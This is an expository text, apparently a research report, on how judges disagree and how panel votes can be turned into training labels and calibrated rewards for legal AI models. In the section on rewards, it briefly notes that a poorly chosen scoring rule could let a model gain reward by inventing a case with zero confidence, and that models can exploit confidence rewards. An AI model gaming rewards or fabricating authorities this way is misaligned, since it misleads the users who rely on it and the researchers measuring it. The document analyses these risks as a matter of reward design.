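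| In the party majority on a mixed panel | 54.3% |
| The only appointee of their party | 51.8% |

These gaps are small, and coding errors may blur them, since the language model matched human coders' liberal or conservative labels about 80% of the time. The gaps are also averages over a very long period, and before 1960 the judge's position on the panel made essentially no difference.

When a ruling went against the direction associated with their party, judges dissented about 2% of the time on single-party panels and about 5% of the time when they were their party's only appointee on the panel. So even these lone appointees signed about 95% of the rulings one might expect them to dislike. They must often have agreed that the law required the result. But because dissents are so rare, a judge's recorded vote mostly reflects what the panel decided.

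A lone appointee can also affect the result. Alma Cohen (2025), whose estimates Sapiro-Gheiler and Kastellec reproduce and extend, studied 554,060 appeals in which one party was structurally weaker, such as an individual against a corporation. Panels with one Democratic appointee favoured the weaker party 1.2 percentage points more often than all-Republican panels did. The difference was 3.5 points for panels with two Democratic appointees and 7.1 points for panels with three. The 1.2-point difference is notable because two Republican appointees can always outvote a single Democratic appointee.

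Researchers disagree about why judges don't dissent more often. The lone judge may notice something the others missed, or may threaten to expose a majority that is stretching a precedent. Epstein and colleagues think unequal strength of feeling, combined with dissent aversion, is probably the bigger factor. The explanation matters to anyone turning votes into labels. If the lone judge persuaded the others, a 3–0 vote reflects what all three came to believe, though it doesn't show that they began divided. If one side merely gave way, the vote doesn't accurately reflect the judges' beliefs even at the end.

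Colleagues' influence also makes a voting record a poor guide to a judge's own views. Antonin Scalia voted conservatively 57% of the time in a sample from his years on an appeals court with a Democratic-appointed majority, and 77% of the time on the Supreme Court. But the sample contains only 35 of his appeals votes, and Samuel Alito is a counterexample. He sat mostly with Republican appointees on his appeals court, yet he voted conservatively 39% of the time there and 78% of the time on the Supreme Court.

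### Dissents that owe little to legal doubt

Epstein and colleagues allow for a "dissent preference" in judges who value expressing their views and sit on a court where few colleagues share them. Other judges may dissent in the hope that a higher court will take the case. Such judges may dissent even when they accept that the precedents are against them, and the share of votes on each side then makes the law look less settled than it is.

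Ideology is the more familiar concern. In an interview for *Supreme Court Term In Review* (Lat, 2026), the executive editor of SCOTUSblog said that the Supreme Court split by appointing party in 24% of cases in 2025–26. *How did Trump do in the most recent U.S. Supreme Court term?* (Schramm, 2026) puts the figure at 22.7%. The Court's three liberal justices had dissented together in 9% of cases the term before, according to *Final Stat Pack for the 2024-25 term* (Truscott and Feldman, 2025). In the closely divided cases of 2025–26, Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson always agreed, and Justices Samuel Alito and Elena Kagan never did.

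But someone dissented in about 56% of argued cases, so more than half of the divided cases split along some other line. In the appeals courts, party explains even less. In Epstein and colleagues' sample, judges dissented in 8.6% of cases with a politically mixed panel and in 6.5% of cases where one party had appointed all three judges, and the difference was not statistically significant. Party seems to matter more today. Since the 1980s, judges who are their party's only appointee on a panel have dissented from rulings that go against the party's usual direction more than three times as often as judges on single-party panels. A dissent from 1950 and one from 2020 may therefore be evidence of different things, so a dataset that spans both should record the year of each decision.

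A party-line dissent is poor evidence that the precedents are unclear but, like other predictable dissents, it still shows that judges disagree. If the Supreme Court's six Republican appointees and three Democratic appointees would split along party lines every time a question came up, 6–3 accurately describes that court's views on it.

A single vote count can also cover several questions. In a 2026 case on state laws that keep transgender athletes out of girls' and women's school sports, the liberal justices accepted that the laws did not violate Title IX, the federal statute against sex discrimination in education. They disagreed with the majority about the constitutional challenge, which they would have sent back to a lower court. The count also leaves out disagreement about reasons, since concurrences are counted as agreement. From 1953 to 2008, at least one justice wrote a concurrence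 in 40% of Supreme Court cases, though sometimes only to add a point or answer the dissent.

### The cases that settle

The tendency of clear cases to settle, mentioned earlier, has a standard explanation, which George Priest and Benjamin Klein gave in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984). In a simple version of their argument, a plaintiff sues for a sum *J*. The plaintiff puts the chance of winning at *P*ₚ, and the defendant puts the plaintiff's chance at *P*_d. Going to trial costs them *C*ₚ and *C*_d more than settling. The plaintiff will accept any offer above *P*ₚ*J* − *C*ₚ, and the defendant will pay anything up to *P*_d*J* + *C*_d. They go to trial only if the first amount is larger than the second, which means

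(Pₚ − P_d) × J > Cₚ + C_d.

Suppose the claim is for $100,000 and a trial would cost each side $15,000. If the contract is clear, both lawyers may put the plaintiff's chance of winning at 95%. The plaintiff will take $80,000 or more and the defendant will pay up to $110,000, so they settle. If a clause is ambiguous, the plaintiff's lawyer may say 70% and the defendant's 35%. The plaintiff then wants at least $55,000 and the defendant won't pay more than $50,000, so they don't settle and a judge has to decide.

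The two sides' estimates are most likely to differ by this much when the case is close to the line between winning and losing, because both can see who will win a case that is far from it. In Priest and Klein's model, if the stakes are equal and both sides estimate accurately, the cases that go to trial are mostly close to the line, and plaintiffs win about half of them, however strong the average claim was before any cases settled.

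The 50% prediction can fail if one side knows more than the other, or if a government agency fears the precedent more than the cost of losing. The model also doesn't fit a convicted defendant who can appeal with a lawyer paid by the state and has little to lose, which may be one reason appeals judges agree so often. Parties may also go to trial because they disagree about what happened, even when the law is clear.

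Despite these objections, selection still makes a collection of court cases more contested than the questions people ordinarily ask about the law, though it doesn't change the vote share in any one case. The Supreme Court adds to this effect by choosing which cases it hears. A model that learned from the Court's decisions how often legal questions divide judges could well tell a tenant that it is debatable whether a signed lease is binding.

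### The doubts missing from opinions

A reader can seldom recover a judge's doubts from the written opinion. Cox's judge, for example, might decide a copying case by flipping a coin but could not rationally say so in her opinion. She takes seriously one legal theory under which the copying was lawful and another under which it wasn't. Neither theory makes the answer depend on a coin, so an opinion that gave the coin as its reason would be wrong under both.

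Admitting the doubt could also distort the law. If the ruling rested partly on how unsure this judge was that day, later courts would inherit a rule about her state of mind instead of the rule about copying they needed. Cox concludes that judges who respond rationally to such doubts can write transparent opinions or objective ones, but not both. She acknowledges that other scholars argue candour about hard cases would show later judges which parts of the law are settled and which are open.

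Her argument is philosophical and does not measure how often judges feel such doubts. But if she is right, a language model could train on hundreds of thousands of opinions that contain very few sentences in which a judge puts the chance of being right at 60%. Dissents help a little, since they show that the other side had a case, but in a unanimous case the model has only the confident opinion to learn from.

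### How far to trust a 3–0 vote

Suppose the earlier newspaper case, in which the pool of judges divides 5/7 to 2/7, comes before a court that sits in panels of three. If the judges are drawn at random, they will disagree 61% of the time. In the simple model, the Supreme Court's figures can be reconciled with the appeals courts' if only three in ten disagreements lead to a published dissent. At that rate, 82% of panels will report a unanimous ruling, and about one in six of those rulings will go against the newspaper. A soft label would give each unanimous ruling a vote share of 1.00, although the majority's true share of the pool is 0.71.

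Panel composition can also hide disagreement among judges. Nearly a third of the votes in Sapiro-Gheiler and Kastellec's data come from panels whose members were all appointed by the same party. Such a panel would be unanimous on a question that divides judges strictly by party, even if its members had no reluctance to dissent.

A recorded dissent is much better evidence of disagreement than a unanimous vote is of agreement, at least on courts where judges have reasons to avoid dissenting. But a single dissent on a three-judge panel always gives the majority a vote share of 0.67, whether half of the court's judges share the dissenter's view or no other judge does.

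## How differently do judges decide the same kind of case?

A single judge usually decides whether to grant bail, how long a prison sentence should be, or whether an asylum seeker may stay. These decisions have no dissents, so a soft label taken from the one vote would always be 1.00. To find out how far such judges differ, researchers either give many judges the same file or compare judges who receive similar cases by chance.

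### One file, fifty judges

In the spring of 1974, fifty federal trial judges in New York, Connecticut and Vermont gave hypothetical sentences to the same defendants. For *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study*, Partridge and Eldridge (1974) sent them 30 presentence reports, in which a probation officer describes the crime and the offender. Twenty came from real cases that were typical of the courts' work, with names and other identifying details changed. The other ten tested the effect of particular features, such as whether the defendant had pleaded guilty or gone to trial. No judge received a case he or she had actually sentenced.

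In the extortion case, the sentences ranged from three years in prison to twenty years and a $65,000 fine. Parole would have narrowed the gap, since the defendant could have applied for release after one year under the mildest sentence and after six years and eight months under the harshest. But parole can't close the gap when one judge would imprison a defendant and another would not, and the judges disagreed about whether to impose prison in 16 of the 20 representative cases. Even without the five harshest and five mildest sentences in each case, they disagreed in 12. In the firearms case, at least half of the 44 judges whose sentences counted chose prison, and at least twelve chose probation.

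Partridge and Eldridge found that almost every judge was relatively severe in some cases and relatively lenient in others, and they found no pattern that explained when. A single number for each judge's severity would therefore miss most of the disagreement. Long experience on the bench did not make judges' decisions more alike.

Nobody went to prison as a result of these sentences, so the judges may have taken less care than usual, which could exaggerate their differences. But they all read the same report, which could understate the differences, because in real life two probation officers might describe the same offender differently. Partridge and Eldridge looked separately at the more experienced judges in eight cases involving familiar offences, where carelessness should matter less, and found that the sentences were about as widely spread.

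A more recent experiment tested what influences judges who read nearly the same file. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (2016), Spamann and Klöhn gave 32 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide a real appeal from an international criminal tribunal. They varied a weak precedent and some legally irrelevant facts about the defendant. The precedent had no detectable effect, but judges upheld one defendant's conviction 45 percentage points more often than the other's. Their written reasons never mentioned the defendant's personal characteristics. The size of the effect is uncertain with so few judges, but the result is a reason not to treat every difference in outcome as a disagreement about law. Other researchers have since given the same materials to language models.

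### Cases assigned by chance

Experiments like these are rare because they take up many judges' time. When courts assign cases at random, researchers can compare judges' results instead, since a large gap between two judges must then come mostly from the judges rather than their cases.

Asylum is the best-known example. Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag's *Refugee Roulette* (2007) compared decisions by US asylum officers, immigration judges and the bodies that hear their appeals. In the Miami immigration court, Colombian applicants had an 88% chance of winning before one judge and a 5% chance before another.

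Fischman's *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication* examined a narrow set of asylum claims to make the judges' caseloads as similar as possible. All 2,593 claims came from Chinese applicants in the New York immigration court in 2003, and none arose as a defence to deportation. Among the 27 judges with at least 50 of these cases, the share of claims granted ranged from 2% to 89%. The judges were spread fairly evenly across that range, so a few extreme judges do not explain it. Fischman counted withdrawn and abandoned claims as refusals. Applicants gave up more often when they drew a judge who seldom granted asylum, so leaving those claims out would have made the strict judges look more generous.

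Courts don't always assign cases at random, though. *The Judge Variable* (Zambrano, 2025) describes a newer asylum study by Barale, Rovatsos and Bhuta, which compared three judges who granted many claims with three who granted few or none. Minors and LGBTQIA+ applicants disproportionately appeared before the low-granting judges. These applicants did much better before the high-granting judges, but some of that gap could reflect differences between the claims.

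In criminal sentencing, Anderson, Kling and Stith's *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (1999) used random assignment to study the federal guidelines that took effect in 1987. Before the guidelines, the average sentences of two typical judges differed by about 17%, or 4.9 months. In the following years, the gap fell to about 11%, or 3.9 months. Both figures look small next to the three-to-twenty-year range in the extortion case, partly because they compare averages, and a judge who is harsh with half the defendants and lenient with the other half can have an ordinary average.

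Bail researchers use the same kind of lottery to study how detention affects defendants. Dobbie, Goldin and Yang (2018) compared defendants in Philadelphia and Miami who were assigned stricter or more lenient bail judges. They found that being held before trial made a conviction more likely, mainly because detained defendants pleaded guilty more often. Studies of this type usually assume that a strict judge would detain everyone a lenient judge would, plus some others, but the sentencing experiment suggests that judges don't follow this pattern.

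### What two grant rates reveal

Fischman works out how much the rates show without that assumption. Suppose one judge would grant a share *p* of all the claims in a queue and another would grant a share *q*. Call the share that both would grant *x*. The first judge alone would grant *p* − *x* and the second alone *q* − *x*, so the two would disagree on

p + q − 2x.

Court records reveal *p* and *q* but not *x*, because only one judge decides each claim. But *x* can't be larger than the smaller of the two rates. It also can't be less than zero, or less than *p* + *q* − 1 if the rates add up to more than one. The rate of disagreement must therefore lie in the range

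|p − q| ≤ disagreement ≤ min(p + q, 2 − p − q).

Take two judges with comparable random caseloads, a strict one who grants 20% of claims and a lenient one who grants 60%. They would disagree on at least 40% of claims and at most 80%. For every 100 claims, the possibilities include these:

| Relation between the judges | Both grant | Only the strict judge grants | Only the lenient judge grants | Both refuse | Disagreements |
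|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lenient judge grants everything the strict one does | 20 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Their decisions are unrelated | 12 | 8 | 48 | 32 | 56 |
| They never grant the same claim | 0 | 20 | 60 | 20 | 80 |

The court's records would look the same in all three rows. Equal rates also aren't evidence that two judges agree, because judges who each grant half of all claims might agree on every claim or on none.

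Most people would expect the first row to be closest to the truth, because judges share some idea of what makes a claim strong. Supreme Court votes can be used to check this, since the justices all vote on the same cases. From 2000 to 2009, Justice Clarence Thomas voted in the liberal direction 29% of the time and Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg 62%. With those rates, they could have disagreed in anywhere from 33% to 91% of cases. They actually disagreed in 41%, fairly near the minimum.

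Trial judges may be further from the minimum, because the parties tend to settle the clear cases. Fischman points out that two judges could rank all possible disputes in nearly the same order and still disagree about the order of the few that don't settle. Mixing different kinds of case has a similar effect, because a judge who is generous to most employees in discrimination claims may be the least generous when the employee alleges discrimination against a majority group.

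For more than two judges, the minimum is the average gap across all pairs. The maximum is harder to calculate because three judges can't all disagree with each other about a yes-or-no question. In the New York asylum data, two randomly chosen judges would disagree on between 28.8% and 51.7% of claims.

### Which claims are contested?

Even a researcher who knew the exact rate of disagreement could not identify the contested claims. In the first row of the table, the judges disagree on 40 of every 100 claims, but a refusal by the strict judge could be one of those 40 or one of the 40 that both would refuse. Either way, the file contains only one refusal. Labelling every claim "40% contested" would give the correct average but misdescribe each claim, because these two judges either agree on it or don't.

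Details of the claims can narrow the range of possible disagreement. Imagine that half the applicants come from country A and half from country B. The strict judge grants 40% of claims from A and none from B. The lenient judge grants 20% from A and all from B. Their overall rates are still 20% and 60%, but they disagree on every claim from B and on between 20% and 60% of claims from A. Overall, they disagree on between 60% and 80% of claims, instead of between 40% and 80%. We also know that any claim from B is contested, at least between these two judges. Fischman shows that sorting cases this way never widens the range, though it doesn't always narrow it.

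Fischman's method can't determine from the rates how many claims have no single correct outcome under the law or how many decisions are wrong, but it can rule out some combinations of the two. If every New York claim had one correct outcome, as Dworkin would expect, judges decided at least 20% of them wrongly. If the law left 20% of the claims open, at least 10% of the decisions were wrong. If no judge erred, at least 84% of the claims had no single correct outcome.

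Someone who shares Hart's view could pick a point between these extremes and still be consistent with the data. In asylum cases, the "correct outcome" also depends on findings of fact. Two judges may read the law the same way but disagree about whether the applicant is telling the truth, so a model that treats all of this disagreement as doubt about the law would misdescribe it.

### Does the judge's name improve a prediction?

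A machine-learning model can sort cases by many details at once. If it predicts outcomes better when it is given the judge's identity, it may have learned how that judge differs from colleagues.

Zambrano tested this on 18,937 rulings by French appeal courts about where a child should live after the parents separate. The French Civil Code lists factors for judges to consider but doesn't specify how to weigh them. A language model, Llama 3.3, extracted facts from the judgments, such as what each parent had asked for and whether they lived near the school. Conventional programs then predicted whether the outcome would be the mother's home, the father's home or shared residence. Because French law makes it a crime to profile judges by name, Zambrano replaced their names with code words.

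Thirteen presiding judges each had more than 300 rulings, enough for "specialist" models trained on one judge alone. A "generalist" model learned from 11,975 rulings by everyone else. Zambrano scored the models by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and gives rare outcomes the same weight as common ones. The best specialist scored 92.85 and the best generalist 82.63, but the first figure comes from 63 rulings by one judge and the second from 2,376 rulings by many. A fairer comparison tests both on the same judge's rulings:

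| Prediction method | Judges for whom the specialist did better | Average gain in macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 13 of 13 | 5.3 |
| XGBoost | 9 of 13 | 2.9 |
| Support vector classifier | 9 of 13 | 5.8 |

The specialist models usually did better, despite having far less data, but it's less clear that they learned about the judge. Most of these judges sat in one city, so a specialist could also have learned local habits or the kind of dispute that reaches that court. Siblings may also have given the specialists an unfair advantage. Each child has a separate ruling, usually like a brother's or sister's, and one could have been in the training data and the other in the test.

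Sójka, Steffek and Grabmair (2026), in *Towards Explainable Adjudicative Variance*, used 13,937 decisions of the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes between workers and employers. Their models predicted whether the claimant won, lost, partly won or had some other result. Adding the judge's identity to the prompt of a fine-tuned language model, Gemma-4, raised its macro-F1 from 57.22 to 60.07. A smaller model improved from 49.59 to 52.66 with a "gate", a component that learns how much weight to give the judge in each case. Attaching the judge's identity to every case without the gate lowered the score to 43.41.

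The paper's main result, a gain of 5.1 points, compares two ways of building the model, both of which were given the judge's identity. Adding the judge's identity alone improves the score by about three points, largely from the rarer outcomes. On a score that weights outcomes by how common they are, Gemma-4 improved by only 0.6 points. The researchers ran each version once, so a difference that small could be chance.

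Sójka and colleagues also measured how much the model's prediction changed when they changed only the judge's identity. Unlike grant rates, this method can pick out individual cases where the judge appears to matter. But no claim in the model's training data was decided by two judges, so its prediction for a second judge is inferred from that judge's other cases. The facts are also summarized from the final judgment, in about 80 words on average, so the judge's identity may partly make up for facts that the summary leaves out.

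A judge's name can also carry information about the case itself. Medvedeva, Vols and Wieling (2020), whom Zambrano cites, predicted the European Court of Human Rights' rulings with 65% accuracy from the judges' surnames alone. A Chamber always includes the judge elected for the state under complaint, so the surnames help identify that state, and some states lose far more often than others.

### The parole board's lunch

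A study of Israeli parole rulings is the standard example of how such a pattern can mislead. Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011) examined 1,112 rulings by eight judges, who stopped twice a day to eat. At the start of each session, the judges ruled for the prisoner about 65% of the time. The rate fell almost to zero by the end of the session, then returned to about 65% after the break. The researchers suggested that tired judges tend to refuse because it is the easier answer.

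In a reply published the same year, Weinshall-Margel and Shapard reported that the order of the cases was not random. The board tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and prisoners without lawyers, who succeeded less often at any time of day, usually came last in each group. Danziger and colleagues answered that the pattern remained after they controlled for legal representation. But Andreas Glöckner later used simulations to show that sensible scheduling could produce much of it. Favourable rulings take longer, so a judge who avoids starting a long case just before lunch will leave mostly refusals for the end of the session.

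Hunger may still have some effect, but nobody can tell how much from these data. The time of day would help a model trained on the rulings predict them whether or not hunger affects them, just as the judge's identity helped the custody and employment models, so accurate predictions wouldn't show why the pattern exists.

### Noise or discretion?

In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein argue that variation caused by the judges themselves is a fault. They define noise as unwanted variation in judgments that should be the same, and compare being assigned a judge to a lottery that no defendant agreed to enter.

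One of the book's main examples is a 1981 study in which 208 federal judges sentenced the same 16 hypothetical defendants. The average sentence was 7 years, and two randomly chosen judges gave the same defendant sentences that differed by 3.8 years on average. Some of this variation came from judges who were generally harsher or milder than others, which the book calls level noise. The rest, called pattern noise, came from judges' individual reactions to particular cases. Each had a standard deviation of 2.4 years. To reduce noise, the book recommends guidelines, more structured procedures, and averaging independent judgments.

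Others think good judging requires tolerating some of this variation. According to Fischman, *Refugee Roulette* accepts that tighter bureaucratic control would make asylum judges more consistent, but opposes such control because it might produce more errors and weaken the judges' independence. It favors better training, more resources and closer review on appeal. Stephen Legomsky, another scholar of immigration law, expects only marginal improvements from such measures, partly because he thinks the law does not settle many of the cases. Zambrano likewise treats differences between judges as a stable feature of how they work, not as an error to remove.

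Fischman gives an example of why consistency is not enough. If two judges decide every case wrongly in the same way, and a third judge joins them who decides every case correctly, the court becomes less consistent but more accurate. Consistency has its own value, because people can plan around a predictable rule and because treating like cases differently seems unfair. But guidelines that push all judges towards the average help only if the average is about right.

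The reason judges differ matters. One custody judge may give more weight to keeping a child at the same school, and another to the child's own wishes. The law allows both, and each judge can defend the choice. The argument from noise has little force against that difference, except that the parents couldn't have predicted it. But nobody can defend a judge deciding the same file differently on another day, and Kahneman and his co-authors are right to want to eliminate that kind of variation.

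### What a model should do with the variation

A model designed to show users how contested a question is should reproduce the first kind of difference. If 30 of 44 competent judges would imprison a defendant after reading the same file, and judges on both sides can give reasons, then about 0.68 is a good estimate of the share of judges who would choose prison. The model's answer should include that estimate and explain the reasons. The model shouldn't recommend prison to 68% of the users who ask and probation to the rest, because that would make its advice another lottery.

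A model should report differences that depend on who the judge is. In the asylum example, before the court assigns a judge, an applicant with an average claim has a 40% chance of winning asylum if the strict and lenient judges are equally likely to get the case. Afterwards, the chance is 20% with the strict judge or 60% with the lenient one. The applicant would want to know this, and the model can provide these figures without adopting either judge's view of asylum law. Knowing which judge has the case improves the forecast of the ruling, but it doesn't change how much the two judges would disagree about the claim.

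Mood, fatigue and misread files also make a ruling harder to predict, so a forecast should account for them. But they don't make the legal question more contested, so a model should exclude them as far as it can when it estimates legal disagreement. Ordinary court records are little help with this, because one decision per case isn't enough to distinguish a judge's settled view from the effects of mood, fatigue or error. Researchers would need the same judges to decide the same file twice, far enough apart that they had forgotten their first answer.

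## How can judges' votes become training targets and test scores?

Unlike a single judge's ruling, a panel's votes record disagreement about one case. To train a model on these votes, a researcher must first convert them into a training target, and the choice of target determines what the model's probabilities mean. Which models look good then depends on the test score the researcher chooses.

### Labels for a 5–2 vote

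The table shows how seven labelling schemes treat the 5–2 vote in the newspaper case and two other votes, where 1 means a violation and 0 means no violation.

| Scheme | 7–0 | 5–2 | 1–6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Soft label | 1 | 0.714 | 0.143 |
| Smoothed label | 0.889 | 0.667 | 0.222 |
| One copy of the case per judge | seven copies labelled 1 | five labelled 1, two labelled 0 | one labelled 1, six labelled 0 |
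| Violation if any judge found one | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| No violation if any judge found none | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Unanimous cases only | 1 | left out | left out |

The smoothed label adds one imaginary vote to each side, so 5–2 becomes (5 + 1)/(7 + 2) = 0.667. If judges are drawn at random from a pool and vote independently, this is the best estimate of the share of the pool that would vote with the majority, for someone who initially thought every share equally likely. The label also accounts for panel size, so a 3–0 vote becomes 0.80 and a 17–0 vote becomes 0.95.

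The starting assumption that gives every 7–0 vote a label of 0.89 would make the Strasbourg court look far more divided than its record does. In the data of Xu and colleagues, its judges split on only about 7% of 17,604 alleged violations. If 89% of a pool of judges agreed, 56% of seven-judge panels would contain a dissent.

Lail uses a more flexible version. It starts from a prediction for the particular case and treats that prediction as worth some number of votes, λ:

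label = (λ × prediction + votes for a violation) / (λ + number of judges).

With a prediction of 0.5 and λ = 2, this equals the smoothed label. If the prediction is 0.95 and counts as five votes (λ = 5), the newspaper case gets 0.81 and a 7–0 case gets 0.98. Lail estimates λ from labels already collected, and found that each of a model's predictions about pairs of everyday sentences was about as informative as five human labels.

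Steging and Zbiegień tried the two schemes that let a single vote set the label. One labels a case a violation if any judge finds one, and the other only if every judge does. These labels are odd as statements about the law, because they treat one judge as right and up to six colleagues as wrong. But they answer narrower questions, such as whether at least one judge would find a violation, which a lawyer might ask before bringing a weak claim. Together, the two schemes also give the chance of a divided panel. If there is a 98% chance that at least one judge finds a violation and a 30% chance that all of them do, the chance of a split is the difference, 68%.

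Keeping only unanimous cases gives a model clean examples of questions on which judges agreed, but no examples of questions on which they disagreed. The choice of labelling scheme can greatly change a model's predictions. For one Chamber case in Steging and Zbiegień's study, the average prediction was 0.02 after training on unanimous cases and 0.93 when any vote for a violation was enough to label a case as a violation.

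### Why a soft label leads to the vote share

Training reduces a penalty called the loss. The usual loss for choosing between answers is cross-entropy. If *p* is the label and *q* is the model's probability of a violation, it is

L(q) = −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q).

With a majority label, *p* is 1 and the second term disappears. The loss then keeps falling as *q* approaches 1, so training always favours more certainty. The soft label keeps both terms:

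| Predicted chance of a violation | Loss with the majority label | Loss with the soft label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.714 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.89 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.32 |

Going from 0.714 to 0.95 cuts the loss by most of its value under one label and raises it by half under the other. To find the lowest point, take the slope of the loss:

dL/dq = −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q) = (q − p) / [q(1 − q)].

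The slope is negative when *q* is below *p* and positive when it is above, so the loss is lowest at *q* = *p*, the vote share. The loss there is 0.60, which is the entropy of the vote, a measure of how evenly the judges divided. No prediction can bring the loss below this. Any loss above 0.60 is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the prediction is from the votes. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, use this decomposition to argue that KL divergence is the natural test score for a model trained on soft labels.

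Training on one copy of the case per judge gives the same loss as training on the soft label, provided each of the seven copies has a weight of 1/7. If q is the predicted probability of a violation, the five "violation" copies contribute −(5/7) ln q and the other two contribute −(2/7) ln(1 − q), which add up to exactly the soft-label loss. Steging and Zbiegień list copying and averaging as separate methods and warn that averaging hides individual disagreements. With cross-entropy, though, the copies preserve no more information than the average unless each one also identifies the judge. The weights are needed because without them a Grand Chamber case would count seventeen times and a Chamber case seven times.

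A researcher can also pick one judge's vote at random for each pass through the training data. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, prove that this gives the same loss on average as soft labels, with extra randomness that is greatest where people disagree most. They tested it on 10,000 photographs that many people had sorted into ten categories. With five votes per photograph, the loss measured against the full set of human answers was 0.560 for random votes and 0.586 for soft labels. With all the votes, there was no significant difference. Five votes is close to the size of a Chamber, so the method is worth trying on court data, but the comparison used only five training runs and tested photographs, not court decisions.

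The benefit of soft labels over majority labels has been clearer. Singh and colleagues compared the two on photographs, sentence pairs and judgments of politeness. On all three, soft labels brought the model closer to the human answers without a significant loss of accuracy. They report an average fall in KL divergence of 32%, but the scores they list imply falls of 32%, 13% and 16%, or about 20% on average. The 16% fall was on the politeness data, which most resembles a seven-judge panel because it has 6.7 annotators per text.

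### A predictor for each judge

None of the schemes so far records how each judge voted. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) describes an alternative for ordinary annotators, which trains a separate classifier on each person's labels and combines the outputs by majority vote. Zambrano's custody models used a separate predictor for each judge. Hamilton (2023), in *Blind Judgement*, trained nine language models, each on the opinions of one US Supreme Court justice, and tested them together on 96 real cases.

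Training a separate model for each judge requires many decisions from every judge. Sójka and colleagues instead trained one model for all the judges, with an embedding for each. An embedding is a list of numbers that training adjusts to capture how that judge differs from the others. In *The Predictable Court*, Stiglitz (2026) fine-tuned a model on fifteen years of Supreme Court data to predict each sitting justice's vote.

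Suppose such a model gives five of the newspaper case's judges a 90% chance of finding a violation and the other two a 10% chance. The expected vote share is 0.67. If the remaining uncertainty about each vote is independent, there is a 93% chance that at least four judges find a violation and an over 99% chance that the panel divides. The same predictions can therefore be used to forecast the ruling and, separately, to estimate the division. Averaging the predictions for every judge on the court, including those who didn't sit, would estimate how the whole court divides.

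Modelling individual judges works best on a court like the US Supreme Court, where the same nine people vote on nearly every case. Xu and colleagues decided against it for the European Court of Human Rights, where judges serve limited terms and sit in changing combinations.

### Teaching a model that writes

It would be better to train a chatbot to write the percentage of judges who voted "yes", or to explain both sides, than to train it on seven copies of the newspaper case, five followed by "yes" and two by "no". If it learned from the copies, each user would get a "yes" or "no" chosen at random, with a five-in-seven chance of "yes".

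To teach a model to explain each side, a researcher could train it on pairs of opinions, showing it the facts of each case once with the majority opinion as the target text and once with the dissent. This would expose the model to the reasons, which vote shares leave out. It would learn much less about how many judges accept each set of reasons, because a 6–1 case and a 4–3 case both supply one text for each side. Weighting each opinion by the number of judges who joined it would help only a little, because the loss adds up over thousands of words and few of them reveal which side won.

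The closest experiments used such opinions for other purposes. *Comparing the Performance of NLP Toolkits and Evaluation measures in Legal Tech* (2021) trained classifiers to tell dissents from majority opinions, using 19,927 texts split almost evenly between the two. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) gave models the court's opinion and the dissent from the same case together, but only to test them. Every model's agreement with human readers was higher when it received the two as a pair.

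Researchers can train the percentage with reinforcement learning. The model writes an answer, a program gives it a reward, and training makes highly rewarded answers more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that a lucky guess then gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, which encourages overconfident guessing.

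Their remedy is a proper scoring rule, a way of scoring probabilities under which a forecaster does best, on average, by giving the true probability. Two common ones are:

- the Brier score, (q − y)², where *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't;
- the log score, −ln q if the event happened and −ln(1 − q) if it didn't.

Lower Brier and log scores are better. A forecaster who gives a 99% probability to something that doesn't happen has a Brier score of 0.98 and a log score of 4.6. The Brier score is at most 1, but the log score has no upper limit.

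Damani and colleagues ask the model for an answer and a confidence *q*, then reward it with *c* − (*q* − *c*)², where *c* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. If an answer has a chance *p* of being correct, the average reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q².

The expected score is highest at *q* = *p*, where it equals *p*². The model therefore scores best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct and stating its true chance of being correct. The log score would remove this incentive. An answer with an even chance of being correct would score −0.19 on average, while an obviously wrong answer given with 0% confidence would score 0. On an open question, such as which precedent applies, the model could then score higher by inventing a case and giving it 0% confidence.

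The researchers tested the Brier version on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs. They had removed some of those paragraphs. The ordinary reward left an average gap of 37 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. The new reward reduced the gap to 3 points, with accuracy of 62% compared with 63% for the ordinary reward. On six unfamiliar sets of questions, the gap was 21 points with the new reward and 46 with the ordinary one.

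Used on court cases with "correct" meaning "what the court ruled", this reward would teach confidence in the ruling. To teach the division, the researcher has to score the stated share against the votes. One way is to pick a judge from the panel at random and compute the Brier score for that judge's vote. The average penalty is

(q − p)² + p(1 − p),

where *p* is now the vote share. The model can't change the second term, so it does best by giving *p*.

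Reinforcement learning may be unnecessary here. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) shows that one reward of this kind has the same average effect as training directly on the Brier score. It recommends direct training when the labels are known, as judges' votes are, because this avoids the noise of sampling answers. Reinforcement learning has an advantage when the model reasons in writing before giving a number, because the researcher has no correct reasoning for it to copy. *ConfTuner* (2025) offers a direct method for written percentages and proves that its version of the Brier score leads a model to the percentage closest to its true chance of being correct.

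Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) found in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* that reasoning of the kind trained with right-or-wrong rewards made models worse at predicting how people disagree. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that models can exploit the confidence part of a reward. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) extends Damani and colleagues' approach to distributions over several answers, which a model would need for a court with more than two possible outcomes.

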